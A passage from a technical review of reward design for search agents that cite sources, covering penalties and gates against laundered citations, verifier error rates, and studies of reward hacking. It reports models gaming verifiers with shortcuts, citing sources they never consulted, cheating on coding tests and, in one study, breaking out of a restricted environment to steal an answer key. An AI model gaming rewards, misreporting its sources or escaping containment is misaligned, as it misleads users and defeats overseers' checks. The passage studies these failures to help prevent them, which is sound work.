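The full set also subtracts 0.8 for a citation that disagrees with the annotators. Only the original incurred this penalty. The table compares the original and edited versions under each rule, with an illustrative base reward of 1.50 for the original. The gains in the first three rows don't depend on that value.

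| Rule | Original | Edited | Gain from the edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base reward | 1.50 | 2.31 | +0.81375 |
| Base + L penalty | 1.50 | 1.11 | −0.38625 |
| Full set of penalties | 0.70 | 1.11 | +0.41375 |
| Gate on L | 1.50 | 0 | −1.50 |
| Gate on L and annotator agreement | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The L penalty turns a gain of 0.81375 into a loss of 0.38625. Removing the other penalty then gives back 0.8, and the laundered citation wins again. This can happen in any sum, because an edit can break one rule while repairing another:

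gain = base gain − sum of (penalty × change in its detector)

The change is +1 if the edit triggers the detector, 0 if it makes no difference and −1 if it switches the detector off. A penalty helps the edit when the change is −1, so new penalties are guaranteed to do no harm only if no edit switches off their detectors. A rejected edit succeeds again when it regains at least as much as it was losing. Here it regains 0.8 and was losing 0.38625, so it succeeds.

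The rest of the data fits this account. Among originals that disagreed with the annotators, 13.92% of the worst-case edits succeeded under the full set of penalties, compared with 0.22% among the other originals. A larger L penalty would fix the example, but it would have to exceed 1.61375 instead of 0.81375. The designer would also have to recalculate it whenever they added another penalty.

The penalty for disagreeing with the annotators is also flawed because their lists omit some passages that support the answer. Largely for this reason, the full set of checks penalised about a quarter of the rollouts that had followed a separate list of rules for valid searches and citations.

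### What a hard gate would do with the same pair

Liu and colleagues didn't test a multiplicative gate, but the effect follows from the definitions. A gate on membership alone would multiply the base reward by 1 − L:

R = R₀ × (1 − L)

The original keeps its 1.50, and the edited version gets 0 however much its grounding improves.

Adding a second check to the gate can let the laundered citation tie with the original, but not beat it. If the gate also requires agreement with the annotators, the original fails that check and the edited version fails the membership check, so both get 0. HERALD counts a tie as a successful attack because the reward no longer favours the honest rollout.

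A gate can also backfire if the base reward can be negative. *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* (2026) points out that multiplying a negative reward by zero raises it, and that two violations count no more than one. In Liu and colleagues' formula, a rollout with a wrong answer, no grounding and one invalid action could earn 0.30 − 0.80 = −0.50 before smaller deductions. Adding a laundered citation would raise its reward to 0. TRACER avoids this because its reward is never negative. Where the base reward can be negative, the designer could give every rollout that fails the gate a fixed score below the lowest possible base reward.

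The closest evidence from training concerns arithmetic puzzles. *Right in the Right Way* (Damani, Puri and colleagues, 2026) trained a 3-billion-parameter model that could cheat by rewriting the file used to test its solution. The reward combined two scores. One was 1 if the tests passed, and the other was a second model's estimate of how likely the output was to be an example solution rather than the trained model's own. Adding the scores still rewarded cheating. Multiplying them pushed the reward towards zero once the second model detected the cheating, and the trained model did much better at the actual puzzles. On a bug-fixing task, adding and multiplying gave similar results, so the advantage of multiplying depends on the task.

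### Does the model learn to use the loophole?

HERALD's audit shows which of two texts a reward scores higher. It doesn't show that a model would write the higher-scoring one, because training can only reinforce laundering that already occurs in some rollouts.

Liu and colleagues trained two copies of the same model, one on the base reward alone and one with the L penalty added. Each run lasted 912 updates and produced 58,368 rollouts. In the run with the penalty, L applied to only 18 rollouts, or about 0.03%. L may have applied so rarely because laundering requires the model to produce an identifier it hasn't seen in that rollout, which is hard if identifiers are arbitrary numbers and easier if they are page titles or well-known web addresses.

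The 18 rollouts fell into seven of the 7,296 groups, and group normalisation further reduced their effect. If a share p of the rollouts in a group launder a citation and each loses λ, the group mean falls by λp. Relative to the mean, a laundering rollout therefore drops by λ(1 − p), while an honest one rises by λp. Averaging the squared changes gives the formula introduced with group-relative training:

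p × λ²(1 − p)² + (1 − p) × λ²p² = λ²p(1 − p)

With λ = 1.2, this is about 0.16 if one rollout in eight launders a citation and 0.36 if four do.

In two of the seven groups, the penalty left the advantages unchanged. Liu and colleagues explain this with the formula, which gives zero only if every rollout in a group has the same detector value. But two groups of eight laundering rollouts would use 16 of the 18, leaving two for the other five groups, too few for each to have one. At least one of the two unchanged groups must therefore have contained both laundering and non-laundering rollouts.

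Dividing by the standard deviation can cancel a penalty in a mixed group too. Suppose seven honest rollouts each earn 1.5 and one laundering rollout earns 1.4 before any penalty, which gives it an advantage of −2.65. The penalty lowers its reward to 0.2, but the standard deviation grows in proportion to the gap, so the advantage stays at −2.65. *Learning Spatiotemporal Sensitivity in Video LLMs via Counterfactual Reinforcement Learning* (2026) derives the same effect for a bonus given to every correct rollout. The cancellation does little harm here because training already discourages the laundering rollout.

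*GDPO* (2026) proposes normalising each part of the reward separately before combining them, so that differences in one part don't disappear into the total. A rare laundered citation would then always affect the advantages, but a group in which every rollout launders would still produce no signal.

### What the training comparison found

The researchers tested both models on 256 new questions from each of the three benchmarks. With the L penalty, citation precision was 2.02 percentage points higher, the share of annotated evidence that the model cited was 1.46 points higher, and the rate of unsupported citations was 1.69 points lower. The difference in accuracy was inconclusive, and on MuSiQue the researchers couldn't rule out a loss of more than 2 points.

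There was no evidence that the penalty suppressed natural laundering. The model trained on the base reward laundered no citations in 3,840 test answers, so there was nothing to reduce. The model trained with the penalty laundered citations in seven answers, too few to show that the penalty made laundering more common.

When the researchers edited the new answers and scored them with the base reward, laundering edits succeeded less often on two benchmarks for the model trained with the penalty. The success rate of the first proposal was 2.73 points lower on 2Wiki and 2.34 points lower on MuSiQue. If laundering succeeds mainly when the replacement is better than the original source, there is less to gain from it when the model already cites better sources.

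The penalty probably did not cause these improvements, because it changed the advantages in only five of 7,296 groups. Once two training runs differ at all, the models generate and learn from different rollouts, so their results can diverge for reasons unrelated to the penalty. Two runs with the same reward might have differed by as much. Liu and colleagues trained only one model on each reward, and their confidence intervals reflect the choice of test questions, not the variation between runs.

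### What membership cannot show

A cited source can pass the membership check without supporting the claim. If a search for Yamaha's first race returns ten passages, the model can pass by citing any of them, including one about the company's pianos.

*Cited but Not Verified* (2026) tested 14 models and found that more than 94% of the links worked for 12 of them. The share of claims that passed a fact check against their sources ranged from 24% to 77%. The study did not test whether the models had retrieved the links, but a link copied from a search result would pass that test too.

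What a membership check shows also depends on what the log counts as retrieved. Many search tools first return a short extract from each page, and the agent can then open the page to read the rest. *STAMP* counts an address as observed even if the agent saw only the extract. In *Retrieved but Not Read* (2026), models given the same search results answered between 2.6% and 76.0% of questions without opening any page. The study classed citations as unfaithful in 6.4% of answers based only on extracts, compared with 2.3% when the model cited a page it had opened. Singha Roy, Wadhwa and Durrett found in *Quantifying Claim Smoothing by LLM Research Agents* (2026) that the commercial model GPT Luna 5.6 opened only 19% of the pages it cited.

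Counting only opened pages would be stricter, but it would reject an honest citation when the extract already contained the fact. A better rule would accept quoted evidence only if it appears in text the model received, which would stop the model from citing the unread part of a page.

### Testing whether longer training finds the loophole

Liu and colleagues' runs can't settle whether a model would eventually learn to launder citations, because laundering was so rare. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, studied a similar problem with judges of mathematical answers, which sometimes accept empty tricks such as a lone bracket. They defined a trick's exposure as the number of times per training step that the model would be expected to produce it and have it accepted:

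exposure = rollouts per step × how often the model produces the trick × how often the judge accepts it

In all 12 of the main runs where a model began to exploit the judge, the first trick it exploited was the one with the highest exposure. In just six of those runs, it was also the trick that the judge accepted most often. A loophole that the model rarely tries can therefore remain unused, even if the judge would reward it highly.

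The winning tricks had been rewarded between 234 and 804 times before exploitation set in. Liu and colleagues' model laundered citations in 18 rollouts over 912 updates. At that rate, reaching 234 laundered rollouts would take about 12,000 updates, even if the reward favoured every one. If the reward favoured only 6.66% of them, as in the audit's worst case, it would take nearly 180,000. These figures are rough, because the tasks and rewards differ and the rate comes from the run that penalised laundering, but they suggest that 912 updates were far too few for exploitation to set in.

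Lyu and colleagues faced the same difficulty. Their 1.5-billion-parameter model found no exploits on its own in 300 steps, so they mixed examples of exploits into its imitation training at different rates. A similar experiment on laundering could start with versions of one search agent whose training examples included laundered citations at rates of 0%, 1% or 4%. The researchers would then train copies of each version on the base reward, the base reward with the L penalty, or a membership gate, repeating each combination several times. The source identifiers would have to be page titles or something else the model could recall, because otherwise it would have little chance to launder.

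The questions should include some where the agent's searches usually miss the best passage, because the agent has the most to gain there from citing a passage it never retrieved. Lyu and colleagues likewise saw exploitation only on hard problems, where a trick that the verifier accepted was often the only success in its group. At each checkpoint, the researchers would record how often the model laundered citations on new questions and whether those rollouts scored above their group's average.

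If laundering grew under the base reward but shrank under the penalty or the gate, models could learn the loophole and the membership check would prevent it. If laundering shrank under the base reward too, the existing small penalty would be enough in practice, because most laundered citations already lower the reward. Planted examples can show only what happens once a model has started laundering. Testing whether a model would start on its own would also require continuing the runs without planted examples for many times the original 912 updates.

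## How accurate must a verifier be when support is a matter of judgement?

A program can tell without error whether a model retrieved a source, but judging whether the source supports a claim usually takes a trained model. A hard gate that checks support, such as the one Yu and colleagues built for TRACER, is therefore subject to that model's errors. It can pass a claim that its source doesn't support (a false acceptance) or fail a claim that its source does support (a false rejection).

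No single accuracy figure makes a judge good enough for an all-or-nothing reward. The harm from false rejections depends on how many claims an answer contains, and the harm from false acceptances depends on whether the model can learn to cause them.

### How a gate compounds the judge's errors

Suppose a judge wrongly rejects 5% of supported claims and wrongly accepts 5% of unsupported ones, and its errors are independent. An answer with ten supported claims passes with probability 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%, so about 40% of such answers earn nothing. If one of the ten claims is unsupported, the answer passes only if the judge wrongly accepts that claim and correctly accepts the other nine, which has probability 0.05 × 0.95⁹, or about 3%.

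| Claims in the answer | All supported: chance of passing | One unsupported: chance of passing |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 86% | 4.5% |
| 10 | 60% | 3.2% |
| 30 | 21% | 1.1% |

Whatever the length of the answers, the sound one is 19 times as likely to pass as the flawed one (0.95/0.05). False rejections make rewards rarer, but on average they don't change which of the two answers training favours. For 90% of sound answers to pass, the judge can wrongly reject at most 3.5% of supported claims when an answer has three claims, 1% when it has ten and 0.35% when it has thirty.

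False acceptances do the most damage when flawed answers are common. If a judge is right 95% of the time, one answer in ten is sound, and each of the others contains one unsupported claim, about a third of the rewards go to flawed answers. The gate is much better at stopping answers with several bad citations, because the judge would accept two unsupported claims in the same answer only once in 400 attempts. But this is true only if the judge's errors are independent. A judge that accepts one unsupported claim because of a misleading feature will probably accept ten claims that share it.

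Designers can often trade one kind of error for the other. For example, raising MedAgent-R1's threshold for accepting a claim would let through fewer unsupported claims but reject more supported ones.

### A weak judge against a strong one

Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, trained the same model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, on medical and science questions with judges of different quality. Each question had a rubric, a weighted list of criteria such as facts the answer should mention, and the reward was the weighted share of criteria that the judge considered met. Deciding whether an answer meets a written criterion is similar to deciding whether a passage supports a claim, although this reward gave partial credit and the criteria didn't concern citations.

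The researchers compared each judge with the majority vote of three stronger models (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6). The weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, agreed with this panel on 82.9% of medical criteria and 75.8% of science criteria. The strong judge, GPT-OSS-120B, agreed on 92.1% in both subjects.

Even 92% agreement could be too low for a gate. On the medical criteria, 3.2% of the strong judge's verdicts were false rejections and 4.8% were false acceptances. These are shares of all verdicts, so they understate how often the judge rejects a criterion that the answer meets. If the answers met 30% of the criteria, the judge wrongly rejected about 11% of those. If errors were also independent, an answer that met ten criteria would pass all ten checks about 32% of the time with the strong judge and 8% of the time with the weak one.

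To track reward hacking, Mahmoud and colleagues saved the model every 25 training steps and looked at the criteria that the training judge credited at each checkpoint but had not credited at the previous one. They defined the exploitation rate as the share of these criteria, by weight, that all three panel members reject.

With the weak judge, the rate rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. With the strong judge, it stayed between 15% and 21% in medicine and between 19% and 28% in science, with no upward trend. The rate's level is hard to interpret because a judge that changes its verdict by chance also produces new credits. The rise under the weak judge is better evidence that training made the problem worse.

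The researchers also tested the medical models on HealthBench, a separate set of health conversations with criteria written by physicians. The model trained with the weak judge peaked at step 200 with a score of 0.293, and by step 450 it had lost a quarter of its improvement. The model trained with the strong judge kept improving and finished at 0.316. The weak judge's own scores did not reflect this decline and were still at or near their highest when training ended.

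Mahmoud and colleagues trained only one model in each setting, so they can't say how much the results would vary between runs. But when they repeated the weak-judge medical experiment on models of 14 and 32 billion parameters, the exploitation rate again started near 39% and rose by about 25 points.

### What the judges wrongly credited

The researchers sorted 53,447 false credits into three groups:

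- **Partly met (36.0%).** The criterion required several things, and the answer contained only some of them.
- **Left implicit (34.6%).** The answer never stated what the criterion required, but the judge inferred it or overlooked a missing reason or qualification.
- **Loosely matched (29.4%).** The judge accepted a related idea, or an answer on the right general topic.

Each has a counterpart in citation checking. GopherCite's quotation about Castleford supported the claim about the rugby team but not the claims about the county and the river. A judge might also infer a racing date from a passage that gives only a company's founding date, or accept a passage that is about the right company but doesn't mention racing.

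The proportions of the three groups barely changed during training and were similar for both judges and both subjects. But the number of false credits grew, and the weak judge gave about seven times as many as the strong one. Training therefore seems to have produced more of the mistakes the judges already tended to make rather than a new kind of trick.

Splitting each claim into single facts before checking it might prevent many errors of the first kind. But it would also give a hard gate more items to check, so a sound answer would have more chances to fail.

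### When the rubric is at fault

A better judge can't correct a reward that leaves out something important. After the medical model was trained with the strong judge, the panel compared its answers with those of the original model. The panel preferred the trained model on 85.8% of questions when using the rubric, but preferred the original on 78.4% when judging overall quality without it.

On scales from 1 to 7, the trained model's answers gained 1.07 points for completeness but lost 2.91 for conciseness, 1.10 for relevance and 0.85 for factual correctness. The rubrics help explain this, because about 90% of their weight rewarded an answer for containing something and less than 9% penalised errors or unwanted content. A model could score higher by adding material, and the answers became longer and contained more false claims.

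HealthBench rubrics also put most of their weight on what an answer includes, so the strong-judge model's steady improvement there doesn't show that its answers were getting better overall. The judge still mattered, because in the medical runs overall quality fell by 2.26 points with the weak judge and by 0.95 with the strong one.

Similarly, a citation gate can pass an answer that is too long or doesn't address the question, even when the judge is right about every citation.

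### Random errors mostly slow training

Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, found that training can work despite many verifier errors. They trained Qwen3-8B to write short programs, and the reward for each program was the share of three tests it passed. They corrupted the test results at random during training but measured the model's progress with the uncorrupted results.

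Each time the model met a question in the main experiment, the researchers had a probability p of reversing every test result for the whole group of rollouts. At error rates up to 20%, the final score was within 1 percentage point of the score without errors. It was 2 points lower at 30%, and substantially lower at 40% and above. These estimates are uncertain, and at 20% the data are consistent with anything from a loss of 2.9 points to a gain of 1.8.

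Group-relative training explains why this kind of error does so little harm. Reversing every result in a group reverses the sign of every advantage, A. The average advantage is therefore:

(1 − p) × A + p × (−A) = (1 − 2p) × A

At p = 0.2, the average is 0.6A, so training still moves in the right direction but more slowly. At p = 0.5, the average is zero.

A citation judge is unlikely to reverse a whole group of results at once, because it usually misjudges individual claims. Plesner and colleagues also tested random errors in single test results. At a rate of 10%, the final score was 0.852, compared with 0.884 without errors and 0.883 when they reversed whole groups. They ran the single-result version only twice, but the lower score suggests that the most reassuring figures come from an unusually harmless pattern of errors.

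Judge errors would also do more damage under a hard gate than under their reward. If a judge had a 20% chance of getting each claim wrong, only about 11% of sound ten-claim answers would pass, compared with 3% of those with one unsupported claim. Sound answers would still pass more often, but even if all eight answers to a question were sound, all eight would go unrewarded about 40% of the time.

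When the researchers replaced the tests with a judge model that predicted their results, the best score was 0.871 with a 30-billion-parameter judge and 0.704 with a 4-billion-parameter judge, compared with 0.900 for the real tests. With the smaller judge, the reward kept rising while the trained model's true performance fell. The researchers ran each judge only once and don't claim to have identified the cause. They also state that the random errors in their study don't represent a verifier's persistent blind spots.

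### Consistent errors can stop progress or reverse it

Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) studied such blind spots in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*. They call a verifier's error random if its probability depends only on whether the answer is right. A systematic error depends on the question and on what the model wrote, so the model can learn to trigger or avoid it.

The researchers trained models with 1.7 and 7 billion parameters to add and subtract decimals, a task where a program can always compute the right answer, and built specific faults into the verifier. Random errors delayed learning but had little effect on the final score, as Plesner and colleagues also found.

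Systematic false rejections had a similar effect. In an extreme test, the verifier rejected every answer in English, so at first it rejected nearly all correct answers. One model learned to answer in Chinese, and the other learned to confuse the language detector. Both then improved at arithmetic.

This may be more harmful for citations than for arithmetic, where the language of an answer doesn't affect the result. A model that learns to avoid whatever a citation judge rejects may give up something useful, such as combining two sources. Egashira and colleagues also point out that if a verifier rejects every answer in a subject area, the model has nothing to learn from in that area.

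Systematic false acceptances did more damage. When the verifier accepted answers that were only close to the right number, it soon accepted nearly every wrong answer the model gave. Almost every rollout then earned the reward, so the model stopped improving while its performance was still mediocre.

In another test, the verifier accepted any answer that contained a certain word. When the word was a polite opening, the model added it to mostly correct reasoning and its progress levelled off. When the word was the name of a programming language, the model began to write code and invent the code's output, and its accuracy fell almost to zero. The researchers tested many short phrases and found that accuracy collapsed when the model already used the phrase often and its answers containing the phrase were worse than average.

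The verifier's initial error rate didn't predict these outcomes. The researchers took the verifier that accepted close answers and made it accept only those on one side of the right number. It then made fewer errors at the start, but the models did worse, probably because the reward now pushed them to guess consistently too high or too low.

### What makes an error learnable

Both sets of results can hold because a model can learn to exploit a judge's consistent errors but not its random ones. Suppose a judge accepts every supported claim and 10% of unsupported ones. If its errors are random, each unsupported claim has an expected reward of 0.1 however the model writes it, so the model can earn more only by finding better support.

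Now suppose that the judge accepts any claim whose cited passage mentions the right company, and that one in ten of the model's unsupported claims has such a passage. The judge's false-acceptance rate is still 10%, but those claims earn the full reward every time, so training makes the model more likely to produce them. If the model eventually makes no other kind of unsupported claim, the false-acceptance rate will have risen to 100% even though the judge hasn't changed.

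However, consistent errors don't always spread. In *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, Zhang (2026) studied tests that programmers wrote for real use and that consistently accept some wrong programs. Five pairs of models with 1.5 billion parameters trained for 400 steps on the same tasks. In each pair, one model trained on the original tests, about three per task, and the other on about a hundred additional tests per task. On new problems, the models trained on the stricter tests scored only 0.20 percentage points higher, and the data rule out an advantage much above 0.75 points.

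About half of the wrong programs that earned a reward contained confirmed bugs, so the original tests were rewarding bad work. But the share of rewards going to wrong programs didn't grow during training, even when Zhang trained for twice as long, and the untrained models already made the same mistakes.

Zhang's and Egashira's results differ partly because the verifiers had different kinds of fault. A missing test for one task rewards a particular wrong program, which doesn't help the model with other tasks, whereas a verifier that accepts a keyword rewards the same behaviour on every question. The errors that Mahmoud and colleagues found are closer to the second kind, because on almost any question a model can leave out half of what a criterion requires. A citation judge's false-acceptance rate for the most easily repeated mistake may therefore matter more than its average rate.

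### When an exact check tests the wrong thing

A verifier can apply its check without error and still reward the wrong behaviour. In *LLMs Gaming Verifiers*, Helff, Delfosse and colleagues (2026) gave models descriptions of trains and asked for a rule that explained which ones went east, such as "trains with a red car go east". A simple verifier checked whether the rule gave the right direction for each train. A model could pass this check by listing the eastbound trains by name.

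The researchers trained two copies of a 7-billion-parameter model with the same settings but different verifiers. One verifier was the simple check, and the other was a stricter check that renamed the trains before applying the rule, so a list of names no longer passed.

With the simple check, the model began to use the shortcut about halfway through training. After 500 steps, its reward out of 10 was about 3.5 points higher than the strict check would have given. Training with the strict check produced almost no gap. This is direct evidence that a reward can teach a model to exploit a verifier, though the researchers ran each version only once.

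Exact citation checks have the same weakness, since a quotation can match its source perfectly without supporting the claim.

### Evidence from larger models

Larger models exploit verifiers too. Helff and colleagues gave 1,000 of the train puzzles to several released models. GPT-5 mini used shortcuts on no puzzles at its lowest reasoning setting, 32 at medium and 83 at the highest. The full GPT-5 used them on only four. GPT-4o, GPT-4.5 and some other models used none, and the researchers believe these models weren't trained with automatic verifiers. Two of the three OLMo models that did have such training also used no shortcuts, so the training doesn't always produce the behaviour.

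Qi, Wright and colleagues (2026), in *Training a misaligned reward seeker*, trained a much larger model, the size of Anthropic's Opus models, on 80 production environments they knew to be hackable. The model learned to cheat in training and then behaved badly elsewhere. In simulated security tests, it broke out of its restricted environment and attacked outside systems to steal an answer key. It appeared well behaved in tests that had no clear grader or where misbehaving could not earn a high reward.

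Their study doesn't discuss citations and uses environments chosen because they were exploitable, so it can't show how often a large model would exploit a citation judge. Naboulsi notes that the model's reasoning showed signs of trying to please the grader in 27% of episodes. A model with that habit might write claims to suit the judge instead of the reader. The study also suggests that a faulty citation reward could have effects beyond citations, especially if it were one of many faulty rewards.

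*Reward Hacking*, a third-party summary of Anthropic's report on its Claude Mythos Preview model, lists citing sources the model had not consulted among the behaviours observed. This shows that the problem isn't limited to small research models, but the list doesn't establish how common the behaviour was or whether a reward caused it. On coding problems that were impossible to solve honestly, the same model cheated 37.5% of the time, compared with 45.0% for the earlier Claude Opus 4.6. An instruction not to cheat reduced this to 20.0%.

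### Testing a judge before training

Developers can look for a verifier's weaknesses before a model exploits them. Ray (2026), in *Before the Model Learns the Bug*, adapts fuzzing, a way of testing software by feeding it large numbers of unusual inputs. A program generates flawed answers and gives each one to a lax verifier and a strict one. An answer that only the lax verifier accepts points to a possible loophole.

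Ray's lax verifiers accepted 83% of wrong answers in mathematics, 87% in requests to software tools and 56% in programming, while the strict versions accepted none. Ray had deliberately put bugs in the lax verifiers and designed the strict ones to catch them, so these figures show that the method works but not how common such bugs are.

In one test of existing software, an open-source mathematics checker accepted 10 of 60 wrong answers, all of which contained the right number without clearly presenting it as the final answer. A stricter checker accepted none of them, but it could read only 76 of the 100 test answers, compared with 90 for the first. A strict citation judge might similarly reject sound paraphrases, so a test needs to include good answers as well as bad ones.

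For citations, a developer could take claims that people have confirmed and damage them in controlled ways, such as by changing a date, adding a detail that the source doesn't mention or substituting a passage on the same topic. HERALD makes similar edits to source identifiers. The judge's false-acceptance rate for each type of damage would show where the judge is weakest. The developer could also summarise the results as a selection error, as *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* does for explanations of access rules.

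Artificial errors may differ from those a model makes. Zhang therefore sampled 16 programs per task from the untrained model and counted how many passed the original tests but failed the additional ones. These counts predicted fairly well which tasks would later reward wrong programs, with a rank correlation of 0.80, where 1 is perfect. They didn't predict how much harm the errors would do.

### Checking a judge during training

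Testing the judge before training isn't enough, because the model's answers change as it learns. The judge's verdicts can't reveal its false acceptances either. Suppose a judge accepts two citations, but only one supports its claim. The training record is the same whichever one it is. Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026) use this reasoning in *Verifier Errors in RLVR* to prove that no method relying only on the training record is guaranteed to find such errors, or to reduce them without also reducing correct answers. They propose having someone check a sample of accepted answers and using the results to correct the training. In their experiments, this reduced accepted errors and increased correct answers.

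Warning signs that are easier to measure may still work in practice, even if they can't give a guarantee. Mahmoud and colleagues had the model write answers with the rubric in view, then measured how much less probable those answers became when they hid the rubric. As long as this gap was shrinking, the model was still learning to do what the rubric required. In every run, the gap was smallest within 100 steps of when the panel's scores peaked, so the researchers could have used it to decide roughly when to stop training.

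Occasionally using a better verifier can also help. When Egashira and colleagues used the correct verifier at one training step in ten, the models that had levelled off mostly recovered. The model whose accuracy had collapsed needed the correct verifier at every second step. In most cases, the models kept the behaviour that the faulty verifier rewarded but learned to combine it with right answers. With a citation judge, a stronger model or human reviewers could score the answers at some training steps, and at more of them if the judge's mistakes reward answers that are worse than average.
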